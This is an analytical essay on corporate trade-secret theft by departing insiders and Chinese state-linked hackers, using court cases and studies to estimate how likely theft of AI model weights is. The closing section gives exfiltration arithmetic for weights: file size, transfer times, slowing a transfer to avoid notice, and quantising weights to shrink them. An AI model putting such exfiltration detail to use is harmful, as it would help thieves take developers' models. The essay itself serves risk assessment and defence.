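Because so many thieves are about to change jobs, companies could check what people copied before they left. To estimate how far back such a check should go, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), also from Carnegie Mellon, examined 48 cases in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*. More than half of the thieves took something within 30 days of leaving.

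For 26 thefts with exact dates, Moore and colleagues measured the gap between the last known theft and the thief's departure, then fitted a curve to those gaps. Counting back from the day of departure, the curve gives each day about a 2.05 per cent chance of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. A check of the final *d* days would then catch this share of last thefts:

1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*

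This comes to 46 per cent for 30 days, 71 per cent for 60 days and 93 per cent for 130 days. Their own simulation gave almost exactly 70 per cent for 60 days.

These figures are rough. A standard statistical test showed that the curve fits the data poorly, but Moore and colleagues kept it because they had so few cases. They included only thefts discovered after the thief had left, which excludes anyone caught in the act and anyone who stole for years without leaving. If companies mostly examine the last weeks of a departing employee's records, they will mostly find thefts from those weeks. Moore and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried their method.

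Retelling has also made the finding sound stronger. According to WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, Randall Trzeciak, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, said that 70 per cent of internal data theft happens within 30 days of an employee announcing a departure. The published estimate covers the 60 days before the departure itself and counts only the last theft in each case.

A 60-day check would have worked well at Apple. Zhang did most of his downloading in the two days before he resigned. Wang allegedly took the source code in 2016, but he also took files in his final weeks, which could have led investigators to the earlier theft. The check might have failed at Ford, because it would have shown the loss but not prevented it. Collins and colleagues describe an unnamed car engineer, almost certainly Yu, who downloaded thousands of documents the night before he left for a job abroad. He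 sent his resignation letter two weeks later, after he had left the country.

Ding's last upload in the indictment came almost eight months before he resigned from Google. On the fitted curve, fewer than 1 per cent of last thefts happen that early. He downloaded the files again in his final two weeks, but from his personal account to his own laptop.

### How the thefts came to light

Resignations prompted several of the discoveries. Apple read Zhang's access records only after his supervisor found him evasive when he resigned. The chemist in Collins and colleagues' study resigned abruptly a few weeks after a trip abroad, which led his employer to examine the laptop he had returned.

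Google questioned Ding before he resigned but relied on his word. He told a company investigator that he did not intend to leave, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, and on 8 December 2023 he signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of sensitive data. He resigned on 26 December, less than two weeks after his final download, so he must have made that download after signing the statement. Google learned of his investor pitch only after he resigned, and surveillance footage then exposed the trick with his badge. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing.

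Logs and cameras usually confirmed a suspicion someone already had. Apple had records of Zhang's weekend downloads and visit, but nobody checked them until he had resigned. Nobody read Wang's until weeks after he left. Such records can be excellent evidence in court even if they give little warning of a theft.

Other thefts were discovered through what people saw or said. A colleague saw Chen taking photographs. In one of the 29 Carnegie Mellon cases, a foreign company had paid an engineer more than $150,000 over more than five years, and his employer found out when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for that company. In another, the recipient's technology improved suspiciously fast and an employee reported a colleague. Some thieves also made their plans public, as Ding did on stage in Beijing. The chemist's LinkedIn profile named his new employer, a foreign competitor.

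Sometimes the authorities noticed first. Officers at the Chicago airport searched Jin only because she gave evasive answers about how much cash she was carrying. Yu Long, who had worked on military jet engines at United Technologies, was arrested in November 2014 while trying to fly to China with documents on the F-22 and F-35 engines, according to ITIF. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage. The French engine company in the turbofan indictment allegedly learned of its infected laptop because American investigators had warned the French authorities. A company would struggle to get this last kind of warning on its own, because it depends on a government watching the hackers' computers.

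None of the nine employers in the table is known to have stopped the first copy from being made. In Zhang's, Chen's and Jin's cases, someone intervened before the material is known to have reached anyone else. The FBI kept GE's fan-blade design from Xu, but five other documents had already gone to China. In the other five cases, more than a year may have passed before anyone outside the scheme discovered the theft.

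Motorola had guards, cameras, firewalls, restricted files and security training. Jin still got past all of it after more than a year away, and few of the documents she copied related to her work. She walked out several times with papers in her arms, even late at night. Bloomberg Law concludes that Motorola might never have known about the theft without the airport search.

### The thieves who are missing

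Records of caught thieves are a biased sample because careful thieves are less likely to be caught. Suppose 100 employees steal secrets. Forty are careless and download thousands of files in their last week. The other 60 are careful, photograph a few pages at a time and stay in their jobs. Employers catch half of the careless thieves, after two months on average, and one in 20 of the careful ones, after two years.

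Suppose that careless thieves commit 40 of 100 thefts and careful thieves commit the other 60, and that 20 of the careless thieves and three of the careful ones appear in court records. A researcher who studied those records would conclude that 87 per cent of thieves are careless and that a theft comes to light after about five months on average, but 77 of the thefts would never have come to light. Shorter detection times in the court records may therefore mean that companies have become faster at catching careless thieves, while careful ones go on undetected.

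Studying only thieves who were caught biases some patterns more than others. Careful insiders probably rely on their ordinary access too, since hacking would add to the risk. But clumsy concealment is to be expected among people who were caught. The link with resignation is also suspect, because a resignation often prompts an employer to investigate.

Prosecutions also depend on which companies look for thefts and report them. By 2012, DuPont, Dow Chemical, Corning, Lockheed and Boeing had each been victims in more than one case, and together they were the victims in 8 per cent of all prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. Bloomberg Law suggests that these companies are better at discovering thefts and more willing to go to the FBI. Court records also make preventive controls look less effective than they are, because there may be nothing to prosecute if a security system stops an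 employee from copying a file.

Thefts discovered by accident are a better guide to undiscovered thefts than those found by checking people who resign, because accidental discovery is less selective. Jin's theft was found by accident, as was that of the engineer exposed by a job applicant. The engineer had kept his job and was selling secrets on the side, so no exit check would have caught him.

Thefts run by a state are probably the most under-represented. An intelligence service has good reason to want a recruit to stay in the job and keep supplying secrets, and Bloomberg Law notes that a government's agents are likely to be more skilled and harder to catch. Chung is the only person in the table who fits this description. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) states that he had acted on Chinese orders since at least 1979, but Bloomberg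 Law reports only that he offered his services to a Chinese institute that year. Prosecutors charged him in 2008, after agents found more than 300,000 pages of company documents at his house.

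## Did stolen technology help the companies that got it?

Companies that received stolen technology had mixed results. Sinovel, a wind-turbine maker, was soon running its turbines on stolen software. CXMT, a memory-chip maker, obtained a Samsung manufacturing process, hired former Samsung staff who understood it and now competes in the same market. Companies in the state-owned Pangang metals group signed contracts worth about $28 million for DuPont's method of making a white pigment, but never opened the large factory they had planned. Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung had 300,000 pages at his house, but that doesn't show whether anyone in China could use what he collected.

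### Sinovel's wind turbines

AMSC, a Massachusetts company formerly called American Superconductor, supplied Sinovel with control systems whose software regulated the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an AMSC employee in Austria, who stole the source code, the version of the software that programmers can read and change, according to IndustryWeek's *China Wind Turbine Maker Guilty of Stealing US Trade Secrets* (2018). With the code, Sinovel no longer needed AMSC as a supplier. It loaded software built from the code onto turbines in Massachusetts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*.

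A jury in Madison, Wisconsin, convicted Sinovel in January 2018 of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud. Prosecutors had put AMSC's losses at more than $800 million, and the judge found that they exceeded $550 million. The Justice Department also said that AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and 700 jobs, according to Crowell & Moring's *When You Commit the Crime Not Only Will You Do the Time* (2018). Adding these figures together would double-count some losses, because a company's shares fall partly when investors expect it to lose sales.

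The judge fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the most the law allowed, and put it on probation for a year. In a settlement, Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC's Chinese subsidiary $57.5 million in two instalments, according to Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018). The fine and the settlement make up the "$59 million penalty" that Crowell & Moring describe, and together equal about 11 per cent of the loss the judge found.

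No court measured what Sinovel gained. A customer that steals its supplier's product saves roughly what it would have paid, minus the cost of maintaining the product without the supplier. If the code saved Sinovel much more than $59 million, the company made money from the theft even after the conviction, leaving aside legal fees and any customers it lost.

### Pangang and DuPont's white pigment

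Titanium dioxide makes paint, plastics and paper white. Chinese factories mostly made it with sulfuric acid, while DuPont used a chloride process that is faster and cleaner and gives a better pigment. Chinese officials tried to buy DuPont's technology in the early 1990s, but DuPont asked for $75 million, according to Courthouse News. They then turned to Walter Liew, an American citizen who had designed a resin plant in China. In 1997 Liew contacted two retired DuPont employees, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler. Liew signed a contract in 2005 to convert a Chinese plant to the chloride process and another in 2009 to build a new plant.

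In 2014 a jury convicted Liew, his company and Maegerle of conspiring to steal DuPont's trade secrets. The three had sold the secrets to Chinese state-owned companies, partly for a planned 100,000-ton factory in Chongqing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty in Conspiracy to Sell Trade Secrets*. Liew's lawyer argued that the secrets were not very valuable to DuPont, the Taipei Times (2014) reported, but the judge sentenced Liew to 15 years.

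People still cite that prison sentence, although the appeal judges set it aside in 2017. They upheld Liew's trade secret convictions but reversed two others, for witness tampering and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to midpage's *United States v. Walter Liew* (2017). They also told the trial judge to sentence Liew again and to read the FBI's rough notes of its interviews with Spitler, which the defence had not seen.

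The buyers got little for their money, at least at first. In 2010 Pangang announced plans for a chloride plant with a capacity of 100,000 tonnes a year. CCM's *Pangang New Chloride-Grade Project* says the project "ended up with nothing" after American prosecutors charged the company in 2012. China Chemical Reporter's *Functioning of the Titanium Dioxide Sector in China in 2014* (2015) lists Pangang as building 100,000 tonnes of new capacity, but with the old acid process. At the end of 2015 Pangang started again with a chloride project less than a sixth the size of the first.

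By 2022 Pangang was one of three Chinese producers using both the sulfuric acid and chloride processes, according to China Chemical Reporter's *Development of China's titanium dioxide industry* (2024). Of the 43 producers, 37 used only sulfuric acid. Pangang therefore learned to make pigment with the chloride process, though perhaps a decade later than planned. It is unclear how much Liew's documents contributed.

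CCM links the failure of the first project to the criminal charges, but other causes are at least as likely. Liew's arrest in 2011 removed the person who was supplying the plans. *China's Titanium Dioxide Industry to Upgrade* (Ren and Bi, 2015) reported that most of the Chinese pigment plants begun two or three years before 2015 had also been postponed, suspended or cancelled. It added that Chinese companies lacked the core technology for large-scale chloride production, and that the country's only three chloride plants were still in trial production. Henan Billions, which was not a defendant in the DuPont case, started its own chloride plant in 2015, ahead of Pangang, which had signed contracts for DuPont's secrets. That December, the American paint maker PPG said it would use Henan Billions' product.

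### Why prosecutors dropped the Pangang case

Prosecutors charged Pangang and three related companies in 2012. Arguments over how to serve a summons on a foreign company and whether state-owned companies are immune from prosecution took about 11 years. The trial began on 7 July 2026. On 13 July prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which bars prosecutors from ever bringing them again, and she agreed the same day.

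Their notice contains no explanation, as Sidley points out. Robert Feldman, one of Pangang's lawyers, suggested three reasons in an interview with Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week*: the judge had limited the evidence prosecutors could use, the opening days had exposed weaknesses in their case, and much of the evidence was old. Feldman has an interest in crediting the defence, but his account fits the problem prosecutors faced. Pangang did not dispute much of what prosecutors said about Liew, but argued that he had repeatedly told the companies he could lawfully sell the technology and had hidden the theft from them. Prosecutors had to prove what the buyer knew, which they had failed to do against Fujian Jinhua.

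Prosecutors had also belatedly disclosed notes of FBI interviews that they had previously said did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer not involved in the trial, called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but warned against assuming that it caused the dismissal, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026). He also saw no reason to think the Justice Department had lost interest in such cases. In Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in Daily Journal on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), he noted that prosecutors have an ethical duty to drop a case once they no longer believe they can prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The simplest explanation for the dismissal is that prosecutors had reached that point, though no official has confirmed it.

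The dismissal leaves Liew's convictions in place. DuPont's secrets were stolen and sold to Chinese state-owned companies, but no court has found that the buyers knew they were stolen.

### CXMT and Samsung's memory recipe

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, the kind of memory chip Jinhua wanted to make. According to prosecutors and court testimony reported by Edaily, CXMT recruited a Samsung researcher soon after its founding and through him or her obtained Samsung's recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM in September 2016. The recipe listed the equipment and conditions for each of about 600 manufacturing steps. Just before changing jobs, the researcher copied the key information by hand into a 12-page notebook, which would have left no trace in Samsung's computer logs.

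In one of several South Korean trials in the case, a Seoul court in February 2025 sentenced a former Samsung manager named Kim to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won, or about $139,000. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years, according to DigiTimes. The court gave an employee of a partner company two and a half years. Financial News (2025) reported that the defendants admitted all the charges on appeal. One charge was that Kim had used Samsung's process in CXMT's product development.

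South Korea's Supreme Court later sent Kim's case back because the lower courts had treated several separate disclosures as one offence. The Seoul High Court then found him guilty again and fined him 200 million won, according to the Miami Herald. The Supreme Court objected to how the offences were counted, which gives no reason to doubt that the leak happened.

On 22 April 2026 the Seoul court sentenced Jeon, a former Samsung researcher, to seven years in prison. He was one of ten people indicted in 2025, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Jeon had moved to CXMT with a former Samsung executive, and CXMT paid him about 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) over six years. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won developing the technology, according to MDToday's *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in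 Prison*. Jeon's pay was less than 0.2 per cent of that, but the full cost of copying was much higher because CXMT also had to pay other engineers, build a factory and make the process work.

South Korean authorities say the leak helped China later develop high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips. The claim is plausible because high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips, so a company has to make good DRAM first. But the 2016 recipe did not cover stacking, and nobody has measured how much of CXMT's later progress came from Samsung.

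CXMT has grown. In 2025 it announced plans to raise 29.5 billion yuan, or about $4.3 billion, by selling shares, according to Profit's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). But the courts convicted individuals, not CXMT, which did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### Why code works at once and a process may not

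A copied program works exactly like the original on the right machine. Sinovel already had turbines designed for AMSC's software, so the software was all it lacked. A company without such turbines would have gained almost nothing from the same files.

Engineers have to get a manufacturing process working again in each new factory. Suppose a memory chip works only if all 600 steps go right. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, 55 per cent of the chips work (0.999^600), but at 99 per cent only about one chip in 400 does. A second factory could follow the same recipe with slightly worse machines or settings, and its engineers would still have to find out which steps were failing.

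Liew knew that his product depended on tacit knowledge. According to Courthouse News, he wrote in his notes that a plant could fail without experienced people to start it up and maintain it, even if the builders had the stolen drawings. He could consult two retired DuPont employees, but a consultant in the United States can't adjust a reactor in Sichuan every day. CXMT hired former Samsung employees and paid one of them for six years.

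People and documents may not be enough either. American export controls cut Jinhua off from the machines it needed. The assessment of an AI theft therefore depends partly on whether model weights are more like Sinovel's software or more like a chip recipe, which can't be used without the right machines.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

Court records can't show how much stolen technology helps on average, because they miss undiscovered thefts. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) avoids this problem by using the East German spy service's own records of the information its informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989, including material from informants whom West Germany never caught.

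The two economists measured the gap between West and East Germany in each sector's total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets beyond what its workers and capital would explain. They found that the gap narrowed more in sectors where the spies had supplied more information. An earlier version of the study gave similar results with output per worker instead, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

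Their published estimate is that, without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. West Germany was then 3.6 times as productive as East Germany, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020), which summarizes the 2017 working paper. Without the espionage, it would have been about 4.2 times as productive. Two decades of state espionage made a noticeable difference, but East Germany remained far behind.

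Other summaries give smaller effects because they also rely on the working paper. The Barcelona summary says the gap would have been 9.5 per cent bigger without the spying, which means the spying lowered the ratio by about 8.7 per cent. The published estimate is roughly 50 per cent larger than that.

ITIF also reports that espionage raised productivity in electronics by 41 per cent, and that a programme costing €11 million created €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. That return probably overstates what theft is worth to a company, because €11 million seems far too little to include what East German factories spent on using the information.

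Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information. The benefit was largest in sectors where East Germany was not too far behind, presumably because its engineers could understand what they received and had the equipment to use it. The number of pages stolen is therefore a poor measure of a theft's importance, and a 12-page notebook may be more useful than 300,000 pages of company papers.

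Spies may concentrate on industries their government is already trying to improve, so some of the gain attributed to spying could come from the government's other efforts. Spying may also have added more in East Germany than it would in China today for a company that can license technology, buy machines and hire foreign engineers, because Western export controls limited what East Germany could openly buy.

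### Copying advanced weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, are more sceptical that theft helps. They argue that technology has become so much more complex that copying no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced warship of its day. China has found it much harder to build jet fighters that rival American ones, despite the information it could get through globalization and hacking. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, they said that complexity had greatly reduced the advantage of industrial espionage and reverse engineering.

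Other scholars challenged the Gillis' argument. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated it in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal as the original. The political scientist Robert Farley also responded, and the Gillis answered him in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Their dispute with him was partly over which historical comparisons suit China's rise.

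The answer depends heavily on which technology is used for comparison. A modern fighter is one of the hardest things to copy, because thousands of parts have to work together and many of them, such as the engine, are difficult to make even on their own. That difficulty fits the aerospace cases, in which Chinese officers wanted specialists as well as documents. But a fighter is a poor guide to turbine software, and CXMT's progress suggests that a company can copy a very complex process if it also hires people who have run it.

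The Gillis' argument is also compatible with the East German results, because they ask whether a country can match the leader's best weapons, while Glitz and Meyersson ask whether it narrows the gap. A stolen design could save a Chinese engine maker several years of work and still leave it with an engine worse than GE's. Those saved years matter to anyone worried about losing a lead, even if the thief never catches up.

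## Are state hacking campaigns a better comparison?

People who warn about AI theft mostly worry about spies. Amodei spoke of Chinese spies and Cilluffo of MSS officers, but most of the prosecuted thieves were engineers who copied files before changing jobs. A critic could therefore object that court cases are the wrong evidence. A state service can hack a company from its own territory, where American police can't arrest its hackers, so its operations rarely end in a trial. When prosecutors do charge hackers, they often use computer-crime laws, and a count of Economic Espionage Act cases misses those thefts.

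### Four campaigns

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the hackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and one of their main goals was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They appear to have got into only two accounts, where they could see subject lines but not the text of emails.

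The security company McAfee later explained how the hackers worked, as CRN reported in *Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code*. Employees received a link that seemed to come from someone they trusted. It led to a website in Taiwan that installed malware through an undisclosed flaw in Internet Explorer. Once inside, the hackers looked for the systems in which engineers store and track source code. McAfee said that many companies guarded their financial systems closely but gave large numbers of staff access to their source code systems. Google did not say how much code it lost, and no prosecution is known to have followed.

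In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army on charges of hacking five American companies and a trade union. Several of the victims were doing business with Chinese state-owned companies or fighting trade disputes with Chinese firms. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* alleges that one officer stole Westinghouse's specifications for pipes and pipe supports while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China. Another allegedly stole information about SolarWorld's costs and cash flow, its lawyers' advice on a trade case, and the login details of almost every employee at Allegheny Technologies. The 31 counts included one of economic espionage. None of the five is known to have appeared in court.

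The third campaign, Cloud Hopper, went through companies that manage other companies' computers. The hackers stole administrators' passwords from a service provider and used them to enter its clients' networks. They moved a client's data through other clients' computers before sending it out, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who allegedly worked with the MSS's Tianjin office as members of a hacking group called APT10. Both remained in China, where US authorities could not arrest them.

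Hewlett Packard first found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012, and outside experts traced the infections back to at least January 2010. The company expelled the hackers, but they kept coming back for at least five years, according to the Reuters report *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019). The consultancy PwC UK and the defence company BAE Systems made the campaign public in April 2017, according to Security Affairs' *US DoJ indicts Chinese hackers over state-sponsored cyber espionage*. Many victims still didn't know what they had lost.

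The most recent case is now in an American court. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese contractor with no known connection to the MSS officer Yanjun Xu, in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him in April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, he told an officer of the MSS's Shanghai bureau on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into the network of a Texas university researching COVID-19, and three days later the officer told him which researchers' mailboxes to open.

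Prosecutors also accuse Xu Zewei of taking part in Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software from late 2020. The FBI says the campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. Xu has pleaded not guilty, according to Punto Informatico's *Estradato negli USA hacker del gruppo Silk Typhoon*, and his co-defendant is still at large. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, calls his case a "rare instance" of a Chinese hacker coming before an American court. The grand jury indicted him in November 2023, according to iTnews' *Alleged 'Hafnium' hacker-for-hire extradited to the United States*, but the case could not proceed until he left China.

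### Hackers and insiders compared

| | Insiders in the prosecuted cases | State-linked hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Employees, usually for a new job or their own start-up | Officers and contractors in China, often in teams |
| What they want | Technology they can use again | Technology, but also emails, passwords, negotiating positions and information on critics |
| Time to discovery | Median of 16 months at most in the nine cases compared earlier | Median of about 4 months in one security firm's 2025 espionage cases; average of 13 months in one campaign |
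| Usual level of proof | Guilty plea or verdict | Technical attribution or indictment |

Some hacking campaigns start with people looking for money, as many insider thefts do. In March 2025 prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and two police officers. According to the Justice Department (2025), i-Soon sometimes hacked on official orders and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it found. It sold or offered data to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police ministry, and priced each email inbox at about $10,000 to $75,000. Su Bin also hoped to sell stolen data.

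Much of what hackers take isn't technology. Most of the material in the 2014 indictment would have been more useful in a negotiation or a lawsuit than in a factory, and the i-Soon defendants allegedly targeted churches, newspapers and foreign ministries. Counting every Chinese intrusion as a theft of technology would make the total far too high.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that insiders are discovered sooner than hackers. Hackers using Brickstorm, malware that Google researchers have been tracking, stayed inside American law firms and technology companies for an average of 393 days, according to SecurityWeek. In *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, the median intrusion of any kind lasted 14 days before discovery. For espionage the median was 122 days, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent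 Cyberattacks*. These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, just as the insider figures leave out undiscovered thefts. The difference is clearer after discovery, because an engineer who resigns loses his access, while the hackers at Hewlett Packard kept returning.

The 2018 charges give some idea of how much a count of court cases leaves out. APT10 allegedly broke into more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies between 2006 and 2018, or about four a year. That is nearly as many as the China-linked theft cases that prosecutors bring each year against all defendants. But the Justice Department described data thefts at only 15 of the companies and two NASA centres. A count of Economic Espionage Act cases would omit this campaign, because the charges were identity theft, conspiracy to hack and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. It would include the 2014 indictment once,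 although that indictment covers six victims.

### Attribution as evidence

When a company announces that a Chinese group has hacked it, the claim usually rests on technical attribution. Investigators compare the malware, servers and targets with those of earlier break-ins and infer that the same people were responsible. They need other evidence to connect those people to a government. This can be careful work, but it has no fixed standard of proof. It ranks below an indictment on the ladder of proof because no judge or grand jury reviews it.

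Specialists disagree about which names refer to the same group. The Justice Department's 2025 announcement lists Silk Typhoon and UNC5221 as two names for one group, APT27. Google's researchers, who link Brickstorm to UNC5221, don't believe UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon are the same group. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues use the cautious phrase "suspected China-nexus" in their report. Counting campaigns by group would therefore give different totals depending on the source used.

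Critics have good reasons to distrust public attributions. Governments publish them when it suits their policy, and the strongest evidence may be secret. In 2018 Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, said that the United States and its allies sometimes knew "who is at the keyboard", according to Good Morning America's *US indicts alleged Chinese hackers for 'unrelenting effort' to steal tech*. Outsiders can't check this claim. Security companies also sell protection against the hackers they describe. McAfee's paper on the Google attack criticized the security of a Perforce product. Perforce (2010) replied that hackers looking for intellectual property would naturally go where companies keep it.

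Officials answer that an indictment is more than an accusation from an intelligence agency. In the Justice Department's *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks*, Carlin described the 2014 charges as a tool backed by the independence and credibility of the courts. He had a point, since prosecutors who indict someone must be ready to prove the case if he is arrested. But the prosecutors in this case knew that the five officers were unlikely to be arrested, so they ran little risk of having to prove it.

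Another reply is that other governments agree. Germany, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued statements supporting the American account of APT10. This support is weaker if the allies relied on intelligence the Americans had shared. The victims' behaviour is better evidence that such campaigns are real, because companies have good reason to play them down. Hewlett Packard's managers cautioned their investigators against telling Sabre, a travel-booking client, everything they had found, according to Stubbs and colleagues. When the US government warned service providers about the hackers, some did not pass the warnings on to their clients.

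Courts have occasionally tested similar claims. Su Bin pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China, and the jurors who convicted Yanjun Xu heard evidence about the break-in at the French engine maker. Both outcomes support the broad claim that Chinese state bodies use hackers to obtain technology or buy it from them, but they don't show that any particular attribution is right. Xu Zewei's trial could be a more direct test if prosecutors present evidence that the MSS directed him. But they could win a conviction without proving that, because none of the hacking, fraud and identity-theft charges requires a link to a foreign state.

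China denies all of these accusations. *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reports that China summoned the American ambassador over the 2014 indictment and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. In 2019 its foreign ministry told Reuters that the government had "never in any form" taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. John Demers of the Justice Department called such denials "ritualistic and bogus" and said that China refused to cooperate with investigations.

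The ministry's denial was too broad to be believable even then, and the verdict against Yanjun Xu now contradicts it. Denials of a specific hack are harder to dismiss. Google said only that the attack on it came from China, and Villeneuve (2010) wrote the next day in *Google’s New Approach* that it was unclear whether the Chinese government was responsible. It is reasonable to count that attack as a theft carried out from China, but not as a proven state operation.

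### One theft, many classes

The alleged break-in at the French engine maker was a hack, an MSS operation and an attempt to get aerospace technology. It was also an insider case, because an employee in Suzhou planted the malware. It therefore belongs to at least four reference classes, and such thefts may be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

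Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability in terms of how often things happen, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The commuter with a steel lock would therefore ignore the bicycles with cable locks. His advice doesn't help when two classes are narrow in different ways. A software company that the MSS has already hacked belongs to two classes, software companies and companies the MSS has hacked. Neither class contains the other, and too few companies belong to both to give a reliable rate.

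Many philosophers have treated this as a problem only for people who define probability as Reichenbach did. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that it also affects the main rival definitions, such as the one that treats a probability as a degree of belief. Some versions of these definitions escape the problem, but only because they constrain beliefs so little that they are no use as a guide to action.

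Hájek argues that an event has no single probability, because every probability is conditional on some description. The chance of a theft might be 2 per cent a year given that the victim is a software company, and 20 per cent given that the MSS has already hacked it, and both figures would be correct. He concedes that this doesn't settle which figure a person should act on.

In practice, forecasters use several reference classes and give each a weight. But when two classes describe different ways of losing a secret, the risks add up and shouldn't be averaged. Suppose a company faces a 5 per cent chance each year of a theft by an insider, which is roughly the rate if 50 thefts a year are spread over 1,000 companies. For hacking, it has the two figures above, 2 and 20 per cent. Weighting these three-quarters and one-quarter gives 6.5 per cent (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 20). If the insider and hacking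 risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.95 × 0.935), or about 11 per cent.

With the weights reversed, the estimate for hacking is 15.5 per cent and the total is about 20 per cent. No formula gives the right weights. A class should count for more if its members resemble the case in question and if its rate rests on good data. For thefts for China, these criteria conflict. Hacking campaigns look more like the operation that people fear, but they rarely reach a verdict, and many victims can't say what the hackers took. The insider cases are less similar but much better documented. A forecaster who combines them should publish the separate rates and the weights with the total, so that readers who trust attributions more or less can work out their own total.

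## Do these cases tell us whether model weights will be stolen?

None of these prosecutions concerned the weights of an AI model. Even Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, took chip designs and software. The cases are therefore a better guide to the risk of theft for an AI developer's methods than for its weights. A forecaster who applies them to weights has to adjust, because weights are harder to steal than documents and would be more valuable to a thief. The public record does not appear to include any theft of weights from a frontier developer by a Chinese actor, but it is too short and incomplete to show that the risk is low.

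### How weights differ from the secrets in the court cases

| Feature | Secrets in the court cases | Weights of a frontier model | Chance of theft | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how needed | A lot for chips and engines, little for turbine software | Little, given the right software and chips | Up, because a thief gains more | Up |
| Size | From a 12-page notebook to tens of gigabytes | Perhaps a terabyte | Down | Same |
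| People with access | About 5,000 at Apple, over 160,000 for some Google files | Unpublished, probably far fewer | Down for insiders | Same |
| Logging | Records existed, but staff read them late | A large, unusual transfer to watch for | Down, if someone can stop it | Same, once the copy is out |
| Ageing | Often years | Months | Unclear | Down |
| Computing power | Rarely an obstacle | Many advanced chips for wide use, few for a small team | Slightly down | Down for a company, less so for a spy service |
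| Interest of states | Proven in the Xu and Chung cases | Probably strong | Up | Up, if armies or spies use the model |

The most obvious protection for model weights is their size. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill a terabyte, 25 times as much as the folder on Xiaolang Zhang's family laptop. Ding's 14,000 pages would come to about 42 megabytes as plain text, roughly 24,000 times less than the model. Sending the model over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take 22 hours. If the thief slowed down to one megabit a second to avoid notice, it would take three months, and by then the developer might have a better model.

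The size of the weights won't stop a patient thief, though. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, and rounding each weight to half a byte halves the file, often with only a small loss of quality. Yanjun Xu's phone backups came to more than five terabytes. But nobody can photograph the weights from a screen or copy them into a notebook, as thieves did with other secrets at Coca-Cola and Samsung.

Security staff can also watch specifically for transfers this large. Apple and Google had records of the copying, but nobody acted on them until the engineers had aroused suspicion in some other way. Few employees have reason to move a whole model off the company's machines, so a developer can block such transfers or require a second person to approve them. Checking records afterwards is less useful here, because a developer can't get a file back from a server in China the way Apple got Zhang's laptop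 back within an hour of asking for it.

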